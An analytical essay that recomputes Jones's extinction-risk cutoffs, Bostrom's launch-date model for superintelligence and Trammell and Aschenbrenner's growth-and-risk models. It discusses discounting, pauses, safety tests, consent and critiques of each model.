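The 91% cutoff depends heavily on how close the discount rate with AI is to zero. With infinite consumption, a halved death rate and γ = 2, the cutoff is 52% if ρ − b is zero, 84% if it is −0.40% and 98% if it is −0.49%. At −0.50%, the value of the AI path becomes infinite. Jones chose −0.45% to keep the totals finite. The 91% shows the direction of the effect, but changing the discount rate by a few hundredths of a percentage point would change the figure noticeably.

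### Whether the result depends on population growth

The birth rate stays fixed when the death rate falls, so AI permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. After 500 years, the population is 12 times as large as it would have been without AI. Jones recognises that this extra growth might be driving the result and responds with a simpler example.

In that example, N people are born every year, each lives for exactly LE years, and each year of life has the same utility u(c). With no discounting, expected yearly welfare in the long run is

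W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c).

If AI doubles lifespans, society should accept any risk up to 50%. Because the population doubles once and then stays constant, Jones concludes that permanently faster population growth is not important to his finding.

The example does show that society could accept a large risk without permanently faster growth. But it supports a cutoff of 50%, and the 91% depends on the assumption that Jones's example removes. Suppose the second model had the same number of births each year with or without AI. With people already at the ceiling of utility, the cutoff from a halved death rate would be

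1 − (ρ + 0.5%)/(ρ + 1%).

This is 25% when ρ is 1% and approaches 50% as ρ approaches zero. It can't exceed 50% unless the discount rate is negative. The rest of the 91% comes from the additional children of people who live longer and those children's descendants.

The example also allows the total population to rise. Suppose instead that births fell as people lived longer, so that the population was the same with or without AI. In Jones's example, halving N while doubling LE leaves W unchanged, so no risk of extinction would be worth taking for longer lives. Longer lives would also add nothing to welfare in the second model, because the death rate enters its welfare formula only through population growth, b − m. With population growth unchanged, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth would fall from 29% back to 4.9%.

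Jones's reply therefore answers an objection about faster population growth but not one about a larger population. Anyone who adds up welfare across all people values longer life here only because it means more people are alive at once.

The 29% can also be justified without relying on births. A person alive today who discounts at 1% a year and faces a 1% chance of dying each year has the same formula for lifetime welfare, with the personal discount rate in place of ρ − b. They would accept a risk of up to 29% for 10% growth and a halved death rate. Someone who didn't discount at all would accept up to 52%. So longer life can justify a large risk on a person-affecting view, but under these settings no such person has a reason to accept 91%.

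Houlden's 2024 summary describes a later version of the second model that avoids the 91% cutoff by using two discount rates, one that individuals apply to their own lives and one that society applies to later generations. If individuals discount at 1% and AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cutoff is close to 25% when utility has a ceiling. In his 2025 slides, Jones also gives 25% for halving the death rate with γ = 3, even if the social discount rate falls to zero. Society can then weight every generation equally without accepting a 91% risk, because each person still discounts the later years of their own life.

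### What Jones leaves out

Besides safety work and the option to wait for it, Jones sets aside the question of how anyone could shut AI down.

The cutoffs depend on Jones's equal treatment of separate deaths and extinction. If extinction were twice as bad as the welfare loss in the model, every cutoff in the second model would halve. With γ = 2, 10% growth would then justify a risk of 2.4%, or 14.5% if the death rate also halved.

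Jones also notes that the AI most likely to bring great wealth may be the AI most likely to cause extinction. If so, the probability to compare with the cutoff is the extinction risk given that the AI is powerful. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being powerful, and only a powerful AI can raise growth to 10% or kill everyone. An overall extinction risk of 3% then means a 6% risk if the AI is powerful. With γ = 2 and no gain in life expectancy, the cutoff is 4.9%, so society should reject the AI even though the overall risk is below the cutoff.

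The fixed ceiling on utility is also open to doubt. Houlden cites an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise it. No amount of wealth could buy modern medicine a thousand years ago, and AI might likewise invent things that no one can buy today. If AI raised the ceiling by 10% from the day of adoption, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to about 14%. Jones's low cutoffs for growth thus depend on the assumptions that more consumption soon stops improving life and that AI won't create anything that changes this.

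## Recompute Bostrom's launch-date model

Unlike Jones, Bostrom counts years of life instead of consumption. The figures below come from version 1.0, which is the label on both the PDF on his website and his post on the web forum LessWrong.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom gets his figure of 40 remaining years without superintelligence by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average, which gives the cutoff of 97.1%.

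The same cutoff follows from death rates. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The cutoff is 1 − m1/m0. Discounting at a yearly rate ρ adds ρ to both death rates:

cutoff = 1 − (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ).

With ρ at 3%, this is 1 − 3.07/5.5, or 44%. At Bostrom's low and high rates of 1.5% and 5%, it is 61% and 32%.

He also considers a more modest success that raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. The cutoff is then 33% without discounting and 15% with a 3% discount rate.

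### The best launch date

Waiting lets safety work reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. To find the best date, Bostrom uses three more symbols:

- p0 is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today.
- r is the rate of safety progress in continuous form. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives r = 0.105.
- t is the number of years until the launch, when the risk will be p0 × e^(−rt).

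The expected number of years a person has left is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1.

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when

p0·e^(−rt) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

and solving for t gives the best launch date:

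t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch now.

Under this model, society should wait to launch until the risk has fallen to 18.6%, assuming it falls 10% a year. At that point, waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have lived to enjoy a successful launch. The delay would therefore make about 2% of people miss out, which roughly offsets the reduction in risk.

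| Risk today | Value in square brackets | Best wait | Life expectancy if launched now | Life expectancy with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 | None | 1,330 years | 1,330 years |
| 20% | 1.07 | 8 months | 1,120 years | 1,121 years |
| 50% | 2.68 | 9.4 years | 700 years | 910 years |

The waits match Bostrom's published table. Life expectancy, calculated from his formula, can vary little with the exact launch date. From a starting risk of 20%, the best wait of eight months adds less than a year of life expectancy. Waiting five years instead would lower it by about 26 years out of 1,120 and cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 12%.

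### Why fast and slow safety progress both favor an early launch

The next table shows the best wait for other rates of safety progress. Its second column gives the highest risk at which an immediate launch is best.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch now if risk is below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | None | None | None | None |
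| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

One recomputed wait differs from the one in Bostrom's table. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table lists 14.3 years, which is the correct wait for an 80% risk. A commenter on the forum recalculated the table and found that it should be about 31.4 years.

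The optimal wait is longest when safety progress is moderately fast. If progress is slow, waiting lowers the risk so little that people do better to launch while they are still alive to benefit. Fast progress soon makes the risk small, so waiting longer gains little. With a starting risk of 50%, an immediate launch is best if the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year. The optimal wait peaks at 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

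Very slow and very fast progress both lead to an early launch, but the launch is far more dangerous when progress is slow. If the starting risk is 50%, the launch happens now with progress of 1% a year, at a 50% risk of killing everyone, and in 1.7 years with progress of 90% a year, at a 1% risk.

If safety makes no progress, the formula gives the same 97.1% cutoff as the launch-or-never comparison. So that cutoff is the right test for an immediate launch only if waiting would not make the system safer.

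### Discounting, better lives and curvature

Bostrom then adds three complications. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the risk falls by 10% a year in every row. The waits are his figures, and the cutoffs follow from his formulas.

| Version | Launch-or-never cutoff | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
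| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Curvature over years of life, γ = 0.26 | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These changes affect the launch-or-never cutoff much more than the launch date. Someone who puts today's risk at 50% would wait about 7 to 11 years in every version. At a risk of 20%, the recommendation changes from an immediate launch in one version to a wait of more than two years in another.

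Discounting alone delays the launch because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. If life after the launch is much better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if the quality of life stays the same. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years. With risk falling 10% a year, the effect reverses once life after the launch is more than about 23% better.

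A better life after launch brings the best launch date forward, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a starting risk of 50%, making life 10 times as good instead of twice as good shortens the wait from 6.7 to 4.1 years. No improvement would shorten it below about 3.6 years, because a larger improvement raises both the loss from waiting and the loss from a failed launch.

Bostrom reports that estimates of γ over years of life range from about 0.15 to 0.35. Across that range, the wait when the initial risk is 50% varies only from 7.7 to 9.0 years.

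Bostrom argues that curvature is plausible because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would refuse it, but would accept any risk of death below 40% for the same prize. Many people are probably more cautious.

This version also produces delays for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 0.1% a year. The best wait in Bostrom's model is then 1.9 years, during which the risk falls from 50% to 49.9%. The nearest years of life are the most valuable, so people want to live some of them before taking the gamble. Even with no safety progress, his formula gives a wait of about 1.7 years, although his table lists an immediate launch for that case.

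One forum commenter asked whether the model would postpone the launch forever if someone ran it again each year. The basic version would not, because the risk keeps falling until it is low enough to launch. The version with curvature and no safety progress could, because each new calculation would again give the next few years the most value and place the launch after them.

### The case for a short, late pause

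The waits so far are for a system that is ready to launch today. Bostrom's fuller model adds years of development before the pause. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is finished, when researchers can study the real system and use its abilities to help them. He then expects progress to slow as they solve the easier problems.

In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, then by 25% over the next year, which cuts it by almost half in 1.3 years. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years and by 2% a year after that.

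In this example, the risk is 50% today, the system is five years away, and safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. If progress stayed at 10%, the best total wait would be 8.4 years, with a pause of 3.4 years and a risk of about 21% at launch. With the burst of progress, the best pause shortens to 1.3 years and the risk at launch falls to about 15%.

The best pause ranges from none to 6.3 years across all eight scenarios and starting risks from 1% to 99%. In 32 of the 44 cases where a pause is worthwhile, it ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of progress ends, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. The recommended length therefore depends largely on how long Bostrom assumes the fast progress will last. He gives reasons to expect a burst of progress but no measurements of how long it would last.

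He also lets society speed up development. In the scenario with a system five years away, a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year before completion, the best plan is to get the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Without the option to speed up, launch would come after 5.3 years. By his formulas, the faster plan raises the risk at launch from about 8% to about 10% but brings the launch forward by four years. The calculation assumes that faster development doesn't itself make the system more dangerous.

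The best pause is even shorter if nearly finished AI makes the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. With a starting risk of 80% and the same five years of development, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the best pause from 3.0 to 1.3 years.

### Safety tests

In the models above, society knows the risk exactly. Bostrom also examines a society that initially considers seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, equally likely and learns more from tests. It runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes 80% of the time. The tests can reveal a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

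When the system is five years away and progress before completion is 10% a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In one scenario where the system already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People still benefit on average, because systems that pass can launch sooner.

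The gain in expected utility never exceeds 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. He also notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results.

The paper describes the seven risks as the risks when the system is completed, but its formula reproduces the published results only if they are the risks today. In the scenario with 20 years of development, for example, the average risk has fallen from 50% to about 6% before the pause begins.

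### Who would want an early launch

Under the basic formula, the best launch date varies widely with life expectancy. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 expected years left would want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 would want to wait almost 13 years.

Bostrom argues that society should launch even earlier if it gives extra weight to the worst off. This group includes the old and sick, as well as people whose poor lives leave them less to lose. He concludes that the younger populations of poor countries don't weaken this argument. Young people can wait longer, but people in rich countries still have more years left on average. He doesn't calculate how much sooner the launch should come.

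One view of fairness would favor a later launch. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. On this view, young people have the most to lose from a failed launch, and old people have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age today because they often bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

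### Should only people alive now count?

Much of the criticism concerns counting only existing people. In a comment on Bostrom's post, Jan Kulveit argued that even existing people care about more than their own years of life, since they want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end.

Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He sees it as one part of a more complex moral view and thinks it useful to study the parts separately. He pointed out that his paper discusses concern for relatives. Old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, which he has not done.

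In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom publish a case for speed while disowning the recommendation, and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before one that includes future generations. Haggstrom also points out that the argument about relatives covers only people already alive.

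Another forum commenter tested how much the restriction matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the wait before launch rises from eight months to 11 years. People alive today would still have an expected 1,008 years of life, and the risk at launch would fall from almost 19% to about 6%. Even modest concern for the future therefore reverses the recommendation to launch almost immediately. Giving future generations full weight, as a similar 2021 model by D. Binder does, favors even longer waits.

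### How much longer would people live?

Several commenters called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and one suspected that it drives the results. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high risk. He added that his later models don't always recommend an immediate launch, even if people could live for a billion years.

The formula supports Bostrom's view that the best wait depends little on very long lives. With risk falling 10% a year from 50%, replacing 1,400 years with an unlimited lifespan shortens the best wait only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. Shrinking the benefit has a much larger effect. If successful AI extends remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the best wait rises to 19.5 years. With a starting risk of 20%, the same reduction in benefit raises the best wait from eight months to almost 11 years. The case for an early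 launch therefore depends on a large extension of life, but not one as large as 1,400 years.

Other commenters objected that people might also live longer through anti-aging medicine or cryonics (freezing bodies or brains for possible revival), without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that progress in either would justify a later launch, but he doubts that many people would choose cryonics and notes that anti-aging research has been slow.

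Bostrom does calculate how the best pause would change if the death rate fell to its post-launch level as soon as the system existed. In the scenario with a risk of 50%, five years of development and progress of 10% a year, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.1 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so he effectively gives it no chance in his main results.

The models also assume that everyone benefits. One commenter asked what would happen if only billionaires received the longer lives. Suppose that after a successful launch, 10% of people had 1,400 years left to live and everyone else still had 40. Average remaining life expectancy would be 176 years, and the launch-or-never cutoff would be 77%, but nine in ten people would face that risk without benefiting. Bostrom acknowledges that some people or countries might gain more than others, but he leaves those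 questions out of the paper.

Another objection is that the models treat death as the worst possible outcome. A commenter warned that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and any chance of a future worse than death would lower the acceptable risk. However, Bostrom notes that a misaligned AI might leave some or all people alive. His cutoffs apply to the probability that everyone dies, so the acceptable probability of misalignment could be higher.

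### Who gets to decide?

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Haggstrom argues that nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees, and he criticizes the paper for not discussing consent. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a 1,000-year life.

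Bostrom answered a similar criticism on the forum. He said that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that a similar analysis can inform a decision about AI, no matter who should make it. He also thinks the process that decides is unlikely to be the most legitimate one.

That reply defends the calculation but doesn't settle who may impose the risk. The question is hard to avoid because people's interests differ so much. A launch in four months might suit someone with 10 years left to live while exposing a young person to a risk they would rather spend a decade reducing.

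### What the 97% figure means

According to a note in the paper, the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One forum commenter used this to restate the result by comparing two launches. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years. The second is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Both give a life expectancy of 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch. The commenter argued that almost everyone would find the second launch abhorrent, and that the first is worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it would probably leave no survivors.

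Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises for any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He also argued that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that the second deal would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives.

The arithmetic in the objection is correct, and it shows why an average is not enough to justify a policy. The 97% figure overstates how much risk is acceptable in Bostrom's fuller models. At a starting risk of 95%, an immediate launch is optimal in his basic timing model only if safety work makes no progress. Even if progress is only 0.1% a year, the optimal wait is almost 17 years.

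### From the model to a policy

Bostrom says he is not advocating any particular policy, but he sums up his analysis in practical terms as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and being ready to pause before releasing it. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the slogan and forget the assumptions, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Haggstrom fears that policymakers will take the paper literally.

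Besides secret or military development, Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may be less willing to pause again when it would help more. If computer hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance dangerously fast once it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it is more likely to become permanent or push work into the military. An international ban could prevent some of those problems if countries could verify compliance, although strict enforcement would make permanent abandonment more likely. He also suggests that the United States and China could agree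 to suspend large training runs temporarily if neither were ahead.

Bostrom estimates that the leading developer's current lead, if any, is only a few months. That could cover the 3.6-month pause he recommends in some scenarios, but the 1.3-year pause in his model would require competitors to stop too.

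## Examine the models in which standing still is dangerous

In the main results of Jones and Bostrom, a world that never adopts advanced AI faces no threat to its survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that nuclear weapons and biotechnology are already dangerous, so a society that stops developing technology still faces those dangers and gives up the inventions that might remove them. The objection applies best to Jones's first model, because his second allows ordinary growth without AI.

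The argument uses a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk accumulates while the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, the risk of nuclear war accumulates while rival countries hold nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, as when an experiment might go wrong the first time anyone tries it. Faster progress shortens the world's exposure to state risk, but the world still has to take the same steps and face the transition risk they carry.

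### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose a stage of technology carries a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe. A society that takes 50 years to get through it faces a total risk of about 5%, while one that takes 25 years faces about 2.5%. A society that stops partway faces the same 0.1% every year indefinitely, so its cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 700 years and 90% after about 2,300.

To generalise this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the annual hazard over all future years and call the total X. The chance that a catastrophe never happens is e^(−X). They then add up the same total over levels of technology instead of years:

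X = ∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA.

Here δ(A) is the annual hazard at technology level A, and s(A) is the speed at which technology passes through that level. Speed appears only in the denominator, so faster progress can't raise the total hazard. If the next technologies are riskier than today's, faster progress makes the annual hazard climb sooner, which may look dangerous at the time, but society also spends less time at those levels.

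This applies to a lasting acceleration, but not to a boom after which society returns to its old path. In that case, society reaches a more dangerous level early and then has to pass through it again. A setback has a similar effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The annual hazard might fall, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century.

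The result has a large gap, because survival is possible only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and nothing in the formula gives a reason to expect that. If the hazard never falls far enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at today's speed. A temporary acceleration then can't make catastrophe more likely, but it can make it happen earlier.

### Why risk might rise and then fall

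In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, larger economies are more dangerous, but people shift their work and research from consumer goods to safety as they get richer. Risk therefore rises and later falls, following an inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve. They use the same term for pollution that first grows and then shrinks as countries get richer.

The model has changed a good deal since then.

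| Version | What raises the hazard | How society lowers it | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner 2020 | Consumption | Workers and researchers produce safety | Growth raises risk at first but improves long-run survival, unless danger grows too quickly with the size of the economy |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024 | The level of technology and, in a separate case, the speed of progress | Society gives up part of its consumption | Accelerating all technology usually lowers state risk; the effect on transition risk is ambiguous |
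| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025 | Existing technology and new experiments | New technical solutions and more willingness to pay for safety | The safest growth rate is usually above zero and may be high |

The move from consumption to technology as the source of risk addresses one criticism of the 2020 paper. According to a forum *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad, the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology rather than consumption, so the 2020 model gave no strong reason to expect those risks to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands this criticism, but part of it still applies because the model assumes society can reliably reduce technological danger by giving up consumption.

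In the 2024 version, A stands for the most that people could consume with current technology, and x for the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either through spending, for instance on detecting pandemics, or through bans on risky products. Consumption is C = A × x, and the annual hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard, α is how fast the hazard rises with technology, and β is how fast it falls when people give up consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, so technology becomes more dangerous if policy stays the same. They also assume that β is larger than α, so a society could reduce the hazard by holding its consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. They set β above 1, which gives safety efforts diminishing returns.

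A planner chooses x each year. While people are poor, extra consumption is valuable and the future is worth less, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises along with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts giving up consumption until the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the harm from the extra danger:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × V.

V is the expected value of civilisation's whole future, and γ is the curvature of utility over consumption. Solving for the hazard gives δ = C^(1−γ)/(β × V), and what happens next depends on γ:

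- If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so V levels off while C keeps growing. The hazard falls exponentially, X is finite, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.
- If γ equals 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. That is too slow, because the yearly risks still add up to infinity.
- If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as the value of extra consumption, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero.

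The condition for long-run survival is therefore that γ, the curvature of utility over consumption, is above 1. In Jones's first model, the same curvature makes society stop using AI after a few years, because it cannot spend to lower the hazard and can protect itself only by stopping. Here, society can buy safety, so it keeps growing and spends much of the proceeds on reducing the hazard.

### What the published simulation implies

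Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with 2% growth, a 2% discount rate, γ = 1.5 over consumption, α = 1 and β = 2. The model starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is the present. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today on is about 65%.

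In the recomputed path, the hazard peaks at about 0.18% a year. Only about 3 percentage points of the other 35% come in the 25 years before the peak. Nearly all the rest comes afterwards, because the hazard takes almost 150 years to halve. Reducing the hazard also requires people to give up much of what they could consume. A century after the peak, they give up about 70% of it, although they still consume about twice as much as they did at the peak.

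The planner spends nothing on safety until the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature potentially unappealing and show that changing the formula would allow some earlier spending without altering the long-run path. They also cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk around 2020, but consider it a large underestimate because it leaves out regulation and work on smaller disasters.

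A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A more gradual acceleration has an added benefit because people who expect a richer future have more to protect, so they accept stricter safety policy before the extra wealth arrives.

Continued growth can still be too slow. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, that power would have to be above 5 to avoid certain catastrophe, given the simulation's values. If technology grew linearly, it would keep advancing, but the hazard would fall too slowly to prevent catastrophe.

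### When the danger comes from the steps

The 2024 version adds transition risk by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). A given advance in technology takes half as long at twice the speed, so the total risk from that advance is proportional to speed^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, speed has no effect on total risk. Ten risky experiments carry the same total risk whether researchers finish them in ten years or in five. Trammell and Aschenbrenner classify Jones's AI model this way, so in his model it matters how far society goes but not how quickly. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and doubles the total risk. This could happen if researchers in a hurry have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk.

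With transition risk alone, stopping completely is always safest because society avoids every later step. This is no longer true once there is state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain, in a passage from the December 2025 version of their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the growth rate that minimises total risk can be finite. That rate stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all".

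The following illustration uses invented numbers and is not from their paper. Let a be the annual state hazard and b the annual transition hazard at today's speed, with ζ = 2. Society has to cross a stretch of technology that takes 50 years at today's speed. At s times that speed, the total hazard is

X = 50 × (a/s + b × s),

which is lowest when s = √(a/b).

| Speed (today = 1) | Total risk if a = 0.1% and b = 0.025% | Total risk if a = 0.1% and b = 0.4% |
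|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.4% | 40.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.1% | 18.1% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 22.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 34.6% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 55.6% |

The safest speed is twice today's when transition risk is small, and half of today's when that risk is 16 times larger. Near-stagnation is dangerous in both cases. A government that knows only that the safest speed is above zero therefore can't tell whether to speed up or slow down.

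Safety policy can widen the range of cases in which acceleration lowers total risk. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, which gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety. In the 2024 model, once this spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and risk aversion over consumption of γ = 2, that threshold is 3 instead of 1.

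Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it assumes that safety spending protects against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases does, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

### The safest growth rate and the best one

Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that below the risk-minimising rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less total risk, so society faces no tradeoff. Above that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and total risk. A society might reasonably accept the added risk, and the best rate then depends on how much people value consumption and survival, as it does in Jones's models.

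However, the claim about the tradeoff concerns risk over all time. An acceleration brings the dangerous decades forward, and people who care mainly about their own lifetimes may prefer to delay them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in their January 2025 slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

In their simulation, if technology stopped today, the hazard would stay at about 0.1% a year. The risk over the next century would be about 10%, compared with about 14% under continued 2% growth. Stopping would remain safer for more than 250 years. After that, growth would have the lower total risk, which levels off at 35% while the risk under stagnation climbs towards 100%.

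The planner in the simulation still prefers growth. But at a 2% discount rate, a year that far away gets less than 1% of the present year's weight, so the planner wants growth mostly for the consumption it brings. The safety argument for growth depends on people caring about the distant future, though the planner whose choices make the risk fall doesn't have to.

### AI is one technology among many

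The results on state risk apply when all technologies accelerate together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that targeted choices may do more good. For example, promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens could reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also say that their paper isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model.

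A pause in AI lets work on vaccines, energy and other technologies continue, and it postpones a step that may itself be the largest danger. The model therefore doesn't support the stronger conclusions that some readers have drawn from it. 2PM argues that a pause merely lengthens exposure to danger, and *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, ends by warning that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all".

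If non-AI dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year, delaying AI by ten years adds at most about one percentage point of risk, even if AI would have removed all of those dangers on its first day. The delay would then reduce total risk if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about one percentage point.

The forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* gives a reason to treat AI as more than a single technology among many. If AI can replace human labour, it may raise growth rates tenfold or more and drive most future innovation. On this view, pausing AI today resembles pausing electricity in 1880. A long pause would then give up much more, but it still wouldn't be the same as stagnation, because an economy without advanced AI could go on growing at its ordinary rate. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* gives the example of nuclear power, where regulation probably slowed US growth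 for decades while other industries kept the economy growing.

Holding back one technology can nevertheless change what people do with others. *Safe stasis fallacy* points out that opposition to nuclear power led to more coal burning, since demand for energy kept rising. An analysis of an AI pause therefore has to estimate what would replace AI, which the model can't do because it treats technology as a whole.

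The same two kinds of risk exist within AI. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating current AI systems from the danger of training stronger ones. Slower progress adds months of operation and leaves the danger of each advance unchanged. A pause stops the advances while it lasts, but systems already in use remain dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner account for risk in the same way, but Gan also lets a laboratory spend the extra time on safety research that makes every later system less dangerous. In one scenario, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, if the research is productive enough.

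### The peak may be too high

A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* asked what would happen if risk is low today but would reach a very high peak as growth continues. Stagnation might then be better than going through that peak.

In the model, stagnation with any constant hazard eventually ends in catastrophe, so over an infinite future even a small chance of reaching safety is better. Over any finite period, stagnation can be the better choice. Suppose stagnation carries a hazard of 0.01% a year, while continued growth leads to permanent safety but only 10% of the time. Under stagnation, humanity's chance of survival would stay above 10% for the first 23,000 years. A person who preferred growth on grounds of survival alone would have to care a great deal about what happens after that.

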